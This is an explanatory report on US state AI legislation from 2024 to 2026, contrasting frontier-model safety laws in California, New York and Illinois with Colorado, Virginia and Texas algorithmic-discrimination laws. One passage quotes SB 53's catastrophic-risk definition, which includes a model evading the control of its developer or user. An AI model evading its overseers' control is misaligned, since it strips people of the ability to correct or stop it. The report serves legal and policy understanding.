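# Why US states passed frontier AI safety laws while their algorithmic-discrimination laws were delayed, vetoed or cut back, 2024–2026

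## What are the two kinds of state AI law, and what happened to each?

Between 2024 and 2026, US states tried two kinds of law on artificial intelligence. A *discrimination law* targets biased outcomes when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. A *frontier law* targets catastrophes that the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models, might cause or help cause. Congress had passed no general statute on either subject, so the states were largely writing the first American rules.

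Colorado enacted a broad algorithmic-discrimination law in May 2024, postponed it, and repealed it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Texas passed a law that year whose discrimination clause covers only deliberate bias. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws, starting with California in September 2025.

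### Four questions that separate them

Four questions are enough to tell these statutes apart: whom the law regulates, what harm it targets, what the regulated firms must do, and who enforces it.

Colorado's 2024 act was similar to the other discrimination bills of that year. It regulated developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, such as employers and banks, who use the system on people. It covered both if the system was "high-risk", meaning that it made a *consequential decision* or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions are those with a material effect on a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care or public services. This definition covers a great many firms, most of which don't think of themselves as AI companies. SecurityWeek's *Attempts to Regulate AI's Hidden Hand in Americans' Lives Flounder*,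 a news report from May 2024, cites an estimate by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, that as many as 83% of employers use algorithms to help in hiring.

The harm was *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful impact on one, that results from the use of an AI system. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the main duty was to take reasonable care against any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination. Because "reasonable care" is a loose standard, a deployer that took certain steps would be presumed, though not guaranteed, to have met it. These steps included writing impact assessments (studies of a system's purpose, data, risks of bias and safeguards), notifying people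 when it used the system in a decision about them, and letting them appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal, whether a person or a program screened the applicants. Colorado added an obligation to look for bias before anyone complained, and to tell people that an AI system was involved. SecurityWeek describes a hiring tool that Amazon trained on old résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon scrapped the project. Applicants rejected by such a tool usually wouldn't know it existed. Christine Webber, a civil rights attorney who has sued over a tenant-scoring system, told SecurityWeek that existing law doesn't work unless people can get at least some basic information.

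California's frontier law, SB 53, answers the four questions differently. It regulates *frontier developers*, firms that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The few companies in the world that meet that test all know they are AI companies.

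The harm here is *catastrophic risk*. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A résumé screener that wrongly turned away a million applicants would fall outside this definition. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's alert.

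Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the committee's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standard for any of this. A developer chooses its own precautions, and the state can penalize it for not following its own plan.

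The two kinds of law differ least in how they are enforced. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and New York's Department of Financial Services enforces that state's law. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and there is no private right to sue, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law also barred private lawsuits under it, after AI companies pushed for that. The threat of a wave of private lawsuits under the new statutes therefore probably doesn't explain why the two kinds of law fared differently.

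### Disparate impact and intent

US civil rights law recognizes two ways of discriminating, and the difference between them runs through everything that happened to the discrimination laws.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer's résumé-screening program passes 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.6. Under a guideline that the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to pass 80 women to reach that threshold.

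The program may have produced that result because it learned from the résumés of past employees, most of whom were men. A neutral practice has a *disparate impact* when it harms one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The 0.6 ratio alone doesn't prove that the company broke the law. The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb that can be unreliable for small samples, and under federal employment law an employer can still defend a screening test by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business.

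An employer would be discriminating intentionally if it set up the program to reject women, or bought it because it rejects them. Proving that takes evidence of purpose, such as an email or an instruction to the vendor. Pass rates alone will rarely be enough.

Two state laws would treat the same program differently. An April 2024 draft of Colorado's law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, defined algorithmic discrimination to cover unlawful "differential treatment or impact", and the enacted text kept both treatment and impact. The developer and the employer would each have had to take reasonable care to prevent a gap like this one, unless they could justify it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and provides that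 a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate that intent. In Texas the 0.6 would be, at most, a reason to look for evidence of intent, such as the email.

### How a bill can fail or shrink after it passes

Governors have vetoed bills of both kinds after they passed both chambers. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a discrimination bill, by 21–19 in the Senate and 52–46 in the House. The governor vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House voted to sustain the veto nine days later (Virginia Public Access Project, *High-risk artificial intelligence*, 2025). An override in Virginia takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the sponsors had no real chance with those margins. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bill that preceded SB 53. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls SB 1047 the first bill at state or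 national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.

In a special session, Colorado lawmakers postponed the start of the duties in their algorithmic-discrimination law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The governor signed the delay on August 28, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The delay left every duty in the statute, but it gave the law's critics one more regular session in which to change it.

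In May 2026 Colorado repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with new ones (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). People still get notices, a right to correct wrong data and a right to ask for human review. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, law firm alert). Older civil rights law still applies, so developers and deployers can be liable if they violate the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (Vivek, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

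New York has its own procedure, the *chapter amendment*, for changing a bill that both houses have passed. The governor tells legislative leaders what changes are needed. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a separate bill in the next session to make the changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains the procedure using the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, as an example. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law. She and the sponsor settled on a version that took much of California's language and kept some of New York's. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier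 AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) describes chapter amendments as a tool that Hochul has actively used in place of vetoes.

New York's bargain looks much like what happened in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations", SecurityWeek reported, and urged lawmakers to improve it significantly before it took effect. Both governors signed a bill while asking for changes, and both legislatures rewrote it before the duties began. The rewrite took about three months in New York, where Hochul had an agreement on the changes before she signed, and two years in Colorado, where Polis had only a request. The usual view of New York as a success for frontier regulation and Colorado as a retreat for discrimination law may be right, but it depends on how much of each original text survived.

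### The outcomes, May 2024 to December 2026

The final votes for Colorado and Texas come from the states' own records. California's come from LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025). News reports supply the other votes, from MeriTalk for Illinois and from Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) for Connecticut. The Illinois signing date comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Lawyers disagree about when Connecticut's governor signed SB 5. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) gives May 27, while Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) give May 29.

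| Date | State and bill | Kind | Result | Final votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Connecticut, 2024 bill | Discrimination | Dies under the governor's opposition | — | SecurityWeek |
| May 17, 2024 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Governor signs | House 41–22, Senate 28–7 | Colorado General Assembly |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Frontier | Governor vetoes | — | Phillips-Robins and Singer |
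| March 24, 2025 | Virginia HB 2094 | Discrimination | Governor vetoes; House sustains the veto on April 2 | House 52–46, Senate 21–19 | Virginia Public Access Project |
| June 22, 2025 | Texas HB 149 | Discrimination (intent only) | Governor signs | House 121–17, Senate 31–0 | Texas Legislature |
| August 28, 2025 | Colorado SB 25B-004 | Discrimination | Governor signs delay to June 30, 2026 | — | Plural Policy |
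| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53 | Frontier | Becomes law | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | LegiScan |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier | Governor signs, on condition of amendment | — | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| March 27, 2026 | New York RAISE amendments | Frontier | Governor signs | — | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| May 14, 2026 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Discrimination | Governor signs repeal and replacement | House 57–6, Senate 34–1 | Colorado General Assembly |
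| Late May 2026 | Connecticut SB 5 | Mixed | Governor signs | House 131–17, Senate 32–4 | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier | Governor signs | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | Levi and colleagues, MeriTalk |

Connecticut's 2026 law counts as mixed because it covers many subjects. Marmor and colleagues report that it requires employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions but does not require risk assessments or address "algorithmic discrimination". The law also protects whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models.

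As of December 2026, the Texas and California laws had been in force since January, and Connecticut's had begun to phase in. Colorado's replacement law, New York's amended act and the Illinois law do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

The discrimination bills with real duties of care drew the most opposition, especially in Virginia, where one changed vote in the Senate would have produced a tie. When legislators in Colorado and Texas considered milder versions, they passed them by margins as wide as those for the frontier bills. This suggests that a bill's strength mattered as well as its subject. Illinois is a partial exception because its law is the strictest of the three frontier laws, yet nobody in the House voted against it.

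This raises the question of why states that gave up on a general duty to guard against bias, which civil rights law has covered for decades, legislated against catastrophes that were still largely forecasts. But the frontier laws were also much weaker than their first drafts. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to build a full shutdown into their models. SB 53 dropped both ideas, and the legislature then removed its requirement for independent audits and cut its top fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's final text also requires no outside audits, and its fines are lower than the original proposal's, according to MultiState. Only Illinois went the other way and made yearly independent audits compulsory. A frontier bill as demanding as Colorado's 2024 act might well have failed too, as SB 1047, the closest example, did.

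## What did Colorado's AI Act require, and why did it never take effect?

Colorado's 2024 act would have made employers, banks, landlords and hospitals check their decision software for bias every year, without waiting for a complaint. The state never enforced it. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed the act, and legislators failed twice in 2025 to agree on them. By June 30, 2026, the postponed start date, Polis had signed a replacement and the attorney general had said he would not enforce the original.

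On a literal reading, Colorado's 2024 act did take effect on June 30, 2026. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not repeal it until January 1, 2027, and does not suspend its duties in the meantime. Colorado employers would therefore be under those duties until the end of 2026, although nobody is enforcing them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old law "never implemented", which is probably the safest short description.

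### A hospital under the 2024 act

A hypothetical Denver hospital with 3,000 employees buys a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. It uses a second program to suggest treatments and a third to decide which patients qualify for discounted care.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the hospital would first have had to work out which of these programs were "high-risk". Hiring is a consequential decision, so the ranking program is high-risk if it is a "substantial factor" in hiring, meaning that its output assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The law would probably still apply if a recruiter read the ranking and then made up her own mind, because the ranking could still have changed the result. The act also lists ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers, that is not high-risk unless it is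 a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The developer, the company that sold the ranking program, also had a duty of reasonable care, which covered the program's intended and contracted uses. It had to give the hospital a summary of the training data, the program's known limits, an account of how it had tested for bias, and instructions for monitoring the program in use. It also had to post a public statement on how it managed the risks of discrimination. If it learned that the program had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. It did not have to reveal trade secrets in any of these disclosures.

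The hospital had the same duty of reasonable care, and a set of procedures on top:

- **Risk-management program.** The hospital had to adopt a policy naming the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce bias, and keep it up to date. The act measured the policy against recognized standards, chiefly the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. It also took account of the hospital's size and the sensitivity of its data.
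- **Impact assessment.** The hospital had to write one for the ranking program, repeat it at least yearly, and redo it within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to cover the program's purpose, its data and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, the steps taken against that risk, and the monitoring after launch. The hospital had to keep these records for at least three years after it stopped using the program.
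- **Yearly review.** Separately, the hospital had to check every year that the program was not causing discrimination.
- **Public statement.** Its website had to list the kinds of high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected.

Suppose the hospital's yearly review found the gap from the earlier example, in which the program passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The act required a deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination to notify the attorney general within 90 days. But the act covered only *unlawful* differences, and a gap like this one can be lawful if the employer can justify its screening. The hospital's lawyers would have had to decide whether the hospital had broken the law before they knew whether it had to report itself.

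The law also required the hospital to tell applicants, before making a decision, that it used such a program, what the program was for and, in plain language, how it worked. A rejected applicant would have been entitled to the principal reasons for the rejection, including how much the program had contributed and where its data came from. She could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a person reviewing the appeal if that was technically feasible.

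A hospital that did all this would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise in court. The act also gave a defense to a firm that found and fixed a violation through its own testing, review or user feedback and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. It preserved all claims under older law.

The act had many exemptions, and they were uneven. The hospital's treatment program was exempt if a clinician had to act on its suggestions and the suggestions were "not considered to be high risk", a phrase the act doesn't explain. The discounted-care program probably didn't qualify for this exemption, because it affected what a patient paid for care and didn't recommend care. The act automatically treated insurers as compliant if they were already under Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms, and banks if their regulators examined their AI systems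 under rules at least as strict.

Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the website statement if they used the system as its developer intended, didn't train it on their own data, and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had written. They still had a duty of care, and they still had to provide notices and appeals and report to the attorney general. These duties would have applied even to a dental practice with 20 employees that subscribed to a résumé-ranking service.

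### From the signing letter to the replacement

The Senate passed the bill on May 3, 2024, and the House passed it on May 8, according to *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* by Forman, Glasser and Shah. Governor Polis signed it on May 17. In a letter to the legislature, he asked for improvements and said Colorado was among the first states to try to regulate the AI industry "on such a scale", according to Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged SB 24-205*.

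The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, more than 20 months later. A long lead time is normal for a law that requires firms to build new procedures, but it also gave the Act's critics, and a governor who had asked in writing for changes, time to change it.

Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had supported strong state rules. Governor Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to consider amendments. Legislators again failed to settle on new terms and agreed only to move the act's effective date to June 30, 2026. Meanwhile, Polis backed Republican efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 state attorneys general who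 opposed those efforts.

EPIC records both failures in 2025 but doesn't say who caused them. *Colorado Act Legislation*, an alert from the law firm Taft, describes several years of negotiation between two camps. One wanted more regulation, especially to protect consumers. The other feared heavy costs for companies with employees or customers in Colorado, and many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid the state.

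The two camps seem to have divided most clearly over liability, and the best evidence is the text they finally accepted. The 2024 act gave developers and deployers separate duties but had no rule for dividing the blame when both were at fault. The 2026 act has nine subsections on that question, which probably wouldn't have been written if nobody had contested it. The text doesn't show which side refused to compromise in 2025.

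The 2026 act removed the exemption for small firms, but it also removed, for everyone, most of the requirements they had been exempt from. Public bodies have no general exemption. The act still covers essential government services and expressly adds decisions on who gets or keeps public benefits. Schools may use their existing procedures for student records instead of setting up new ones, which should save them money. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year to cover the state's costs, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

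In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after the suit began, Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer, with its replacement pending.

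Sponsors introduced the replacement bill on May 1, the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House passed it on May 9, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Polis signed it on May 14. Legislators don't usually write and pass a 24-page compromise in nine days, so most of the bargaining must have happened earlier. The lawsuit may still have sped up the final bargaining, because by late April supporters of the 2024 act were defending a law that would take effect in nine weeks but that the state temporarily could not enforce.

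The 2024 act's lead sponsors, not just its opponents, supported replacing it. Senator Robert Rodriguez was the lead Senate sponsor of both the act and its replacement, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, who had led the 2024 bill in the House, put their names to the new one. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the replacement.

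### The two laws, duty by duty

The 2026 act drops the term "high-risk AI system" and instead regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that helps someone make a decision about a person. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The comparison below is based on the texts of the two statutes.

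| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output assists a decision and could alter it | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At deployment, yearly, and after major changes | None |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Deployers | None |
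| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, bias testing and safeguards | Uses, data categories, known limits and risks, instructions |
| Notice before the decision | To each person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data and sources | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role and the person's rights; more detail on request |
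| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Employers with fewer than 50 staff | Partial exemption | No special treatment |
| Sharing of fault | No rule | By relative fault, under existing discrimination law |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defense for firms that find and cure it themselves | Usually 60 days after notice, until 2030 |
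| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The hospital no longer has to do most of the internal work for its ranking program. It can put a notice on its careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the program's part in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to request more information, such as the program's name and the sources of her data. It must keep records showing that it complied for three years. Neither the hospital nor the developer has to test for bias. The developer must disclose the risks it knows about but doesn't have to look for others.

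The law changes less for small employers, because the 2024 act had already exempted them from the risk program, the assessments and the website statement. The 2026 act treats all employers roughly as the 2024 act treated small ones, and also removes the duty of care and the report to the attorney general.

The new act defines human review more precisely but makes it easier for employers to refuse. It requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and does not default to the program's answer. The 2024 act had no such definition, so a manager might have satisfied it by glancing at the score and confirming it. However, that act let an employer refuse review only if it was technically infeasible or against the applicant's interest, while the new one allows refusal if review is not "commercially reasonable". A national retailer with 40,000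 rejected applicants might be able to make that argument, though a hospital with 40 would struggle to.

The 2026 act also gives hospitals a much wider exemption, removing almost all of their duties for decisions outside employment. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but they can include it in existing paperwork. The imaginary hospital's treatment program therefore needs little more than a line in a patient-rights leaflet. Its discounted-care program still requires fuller disclosures, including how to ask for a correction or a human review, because the act singles out financial assistance. Holland & Knight (2026) also lists new accommodations for insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices.

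The main addition, the fault-sharing section, confirms that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws for a decision that ADMT materially influenced. Suppose a rejected nurse sues and wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 70% at fault because it knew that the program marked women down, and the hospital 30% at fault because it ignored complaints. The developer owes $70,000 and the hospital $30,000. The act doesn't make either liable for the other's share, though existing law may in some cases.

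The developer is not liable under this section if the hospital used the program for something the developer never intended or sold it for, such as choosing whom to lay off. Otherwise, the act voids any contract clause that shifts the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. This may be the law's most valuable provision for a hospital presented with a software company's standard terms. Holland & Knight advised clients to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

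### Retreat or refinement?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revision moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The headline has some merit, since people keep the right to know that software helped make a decision about them, to correct the data it used, and to ask for human review. Developers now face an explicit rule on liability. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the law still applies to organizations of every size, including nonprofits.

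But the claim about outcomes is nearly backwards, because the 2024 act's central duty already concerned an outcome, discrimination. The 2026 act imposes no duty to prevent discrimination, and most of its new obligations concern notices and documents. Its fault-sharing section does deal with outcomes, but through existing discrimination laws.

Business lawyers mostly describe the new law as a reduction. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower", and The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls it "narrower and more operational". EPIC objected that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements, and that the remaining rules exempted many of the industries likely to use these systems.

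A disparate impact shows up only in totals, but the new notices go to one person at a time. In the hiring example, a rejected nurse can learn that a program ranked her and can correct a wrong date on her license record, but she can't learn from the notice that the program passed 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The hospital would have had good reason to calculate those figures every year under the 2024 act, but under the 2026 act it may never calculate them unless someone sues.

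The notices make it easier to start a lawsuit. They address part of a complaint made in 2024 by Christine Webber, a civil rights attorney, who said people can't use existing law if they don't know what happened to them. Colorado kept much of the information that individuals would have received but dropped the duty to look for bias in advance. That is a retreat for a law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, even if the remaining parts work better than the originals.

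### The rules, and the January 1 start

The 2026 act required the attorney general to write rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. It also allowed him to clarify the phrase "materially influence", whose meaning determines how many firms the law covers.

The Colorado Attorney General's office took informal comments until July 13, 2026 and filed draft rules on August 11, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft rules also cover a separate law on chatbots. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for October 26.

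The August draft offered two possible standards for material influence. Under both, certain facts would create a presumption that the software had influenced the decision, which the firm could try to rebut. The standards differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, judged that firms would find the second standard easier to meet, and so could more easily argue that the law did not apply to them.

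The attorney general chose the second standard in an interim draft of October 6. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the choice but wanted further changes. The draft presumes material influence whenever an output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the final decision. For example, if a recruiter sees that a program ranked a nurse last and then rejects the nurse, the law presumptively applies, even if the recruiter reached that decision independently. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the Chamber objected that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accurate software, since a good program will often agree with a good recruiter (Crenshaw, 2026).

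The objection is logically sound, since agreement alone doesn't show that the program changed anything. But the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the hospital has far more of it than the applicant. Most applicants would have no way to start proving influence themselves. Under the draft, a firm can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

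The Chamber also objected to the draft's disclosure rules, partly because of the workload. The draft would make firms name their sources of personal data, down to individual data brokers, while the Chamber wanted firms to name only categories of sources. It would also let people obtain the scores that a program gave them, which the Chamber said could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters. If other companies held the relevant data, the firm would have 15 days to list them all for the person who asked, and the Chamber wanted 45 days.

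Business groups had raised the broader worry earlier. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in July that Colorado's trigger was far lower than that of California's privacy rules, which apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* made a similar comparison in September. They are right about the gap, since a program that only ranks applicants for a recruiter can fall under Colorado's law but not California's. This broader reach is also a reason not to dismiss the 2026 act as empty.

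EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wanted stricter rules. EPIC called the draft a positive step but said that many provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Its counsel, Kara Williams, made the same point at the October hearing. The choice of the second standard gives that complaint some support, because the easier way for deployers to avoid the presumption also lets them avoid the notices, the corrections and the human review.

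Both camps agreed that time was short. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups asked for more time to comply. The Chamber proposed at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw pointed out that such a policy statement doesn't bind anyone later.

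The rules were still in draft at the October 26 hearing, and the Chamber did not expect the final version until shortly before the law took effect. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date. The act does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules are late, the hospital must still post its notice that day, without official guidance on which of its recruiters' decisions the program has "materially influenced".

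## How did Virginia's bill come to be vetoed and Texas's cut down?

While Colorado was still debating amendments, legislators in Virginia and Texas took up similar bills, which set a duty of care and required impact assessments for companies whose AI systems help make consequential decisions. Virginia's legislature passed a narrower version by a handful of votes in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. In Texas, the sponsor replaced his own bill with one that dropped both requirements for private firms, and Governor Greg Abbott, also a Republican, signed it in June.

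### Virginia's narrower copy of the Colorado law

Delegate Michelle Maldonado and Senator Lashrecse Aird, both Democrats, sponsored the Virginia legislation with the backing of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative study body, according to Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025). *Victory in Virginia*, an article by supporters of the bill, HB 2094, said it was modeled on Colorado's act. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in its commentary *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, called the bill "the business-friendly analog" of Colorado's act in many respects, and the bill's text supports that description.

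Virginia's bill differed most from Colorado's act in which systems it counted as high-risk. Colorado's act could cover a program that ranked job applicants even when a recruiter made the final choice. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) also required the output to be the "principal basis" of the decision, meaning that the employer acted on it without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". An employer whose recruiters read the applications along with the rankings would have had no duties under the bill.

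The "or" in that definition is ambiguous. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on 400 rankings in an afternoon without opening an application is involved, but she hasn't considered anything. Her clicking would have been enough to escape the law if the bill applied only when both involvement and consideration were missing, but not if it applied when either was missing. Under the bill, courts would have had to read consumers' protections broadly, which would have helped a rejected applicant, but an employer's lawyer could still have argued for the narrower reading.

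The lawyer would have had other arguments too. The bill excluded systems intended for a "preparatory task" before an assessment, and sorting résumés could fairly be described as one. It listed access to employment among its consequential decisions, but it protected "consumers", a term it defined to exclude anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Courts could take years to settle whether that exclusion covers job applicants.

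The bill covered decisions on parole, probation and pardons but exempted governments, which make those decisions. A company that sold software only to a parole board might also have fallen outside its scope, because the bill regulated only developers that supplied deployers or consumers, and a state agency was neither.

An employer that let the program decide on its own would have faced duties close to Colorado's: reasonable care against discrimination, a risk-management program, an impact assessment and notices. But Virginia's bill required the assessment only before launch and before a significant update, not every year. It did not require employers to check for discrimination annually or to report any they found to the attorney general. It also offered explanations, corrections and appeals only when the decision used personal data that the person had not supplied directly, so a nurse rejected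 based on her own résumé would have had no right to any of them.

The exemptions were generous. A bank satisfied the bill if any regulator had published guidance on high-risk AI that applied to it, whereas Colorado had asked for rules at least as strict as its own. Most regulated insurers were out. Read literally, the bill didn't apply at all to anyone who provides telehealth, so a hospital with video appointments could have claimed an exemption for its hiring software. (The bill also told courts to read exemptions narrowly, so this might not have worked.)

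For firms the bill still covered, a system that conformed to the NIST risk framework or to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would be presumed to meet the related requirements. A firm that found its own violation had a defense if it fixed the problem and told the attorney general within 45 days. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the bill, could also offer 45 days to fix a violation before suing. Fines went up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one, plus the state's legal costs. Each violation counted separately, so if a court treated 400 missing notices as 400 ordinary violations, the fines could reach $400,000.

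In one respect Virginia was tougher than Colorado. Its bill had no exemption for small businesses, and Youngkin made use of that.

### The vote and the veto

The bill passed by narrow margins throughout. Plural's *HB 2094*, a legislative history, records votes of 12–10 in two House committees and 51–47 on the House floor on February 4, followed by final votes of 21–19 in the Senate and 52–46 in the House. Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, the last day he could act.

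The Governor of Virginia begins his five-paragraph message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), by saying that he supports responsible governance of AI. He points to his Executive Order 30 of 2024, which set safeguards for AI in the executive branch. That order is no substitute for the bill, because it covers state agencies, which the bill exempted, and not the private companies that the bill governed.

Youngkin next writes that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups, and that the bill would undermine that progress by "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". He gives no estimate of what the bill would cost. It might well have discouraged some companies, but it would have significantly burdened only those that sell or use software that makes hiring or lending decisions with no person seriously involved. The number of startups in Virginia is weak evidence of how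 many do that.

He then argues that existing laws protect consumers against harms such as discrimination, misuse of data and libel. This is his best point, at least about what is forbidden, because the bill, like Colorado's act, covered only unlawful discrimination and so made no new outcome illegal. But it added a duty to look for bias in advance, which the laws he lists mostly don't impose. It would have added less for applicants than Colorado's act did, because many of those rejected would have received no explanation.

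The governor was only partly right when he called the framework "rigid" and unable to keep up with a fast-moving industry in his veto message. The bill fixed the contents of an impact assessment in statute, but it measured a firm's risk program against the "latest version" of the NIST and ISO standards, so that part of the framework would have been updated without new legislation.

Youngkin's complaint about small firms and startups without compliance departments is better supported. Colorado's law exempted employers with fewer than 50 staff from most of the paperwork, and the first Texas bill exempted small businesses altogether. Virginia's bill had neither exemption. A 20-person dental practice that let software reject job applicants without human review would have needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment, though it could have avoided both by having someone read the applications.

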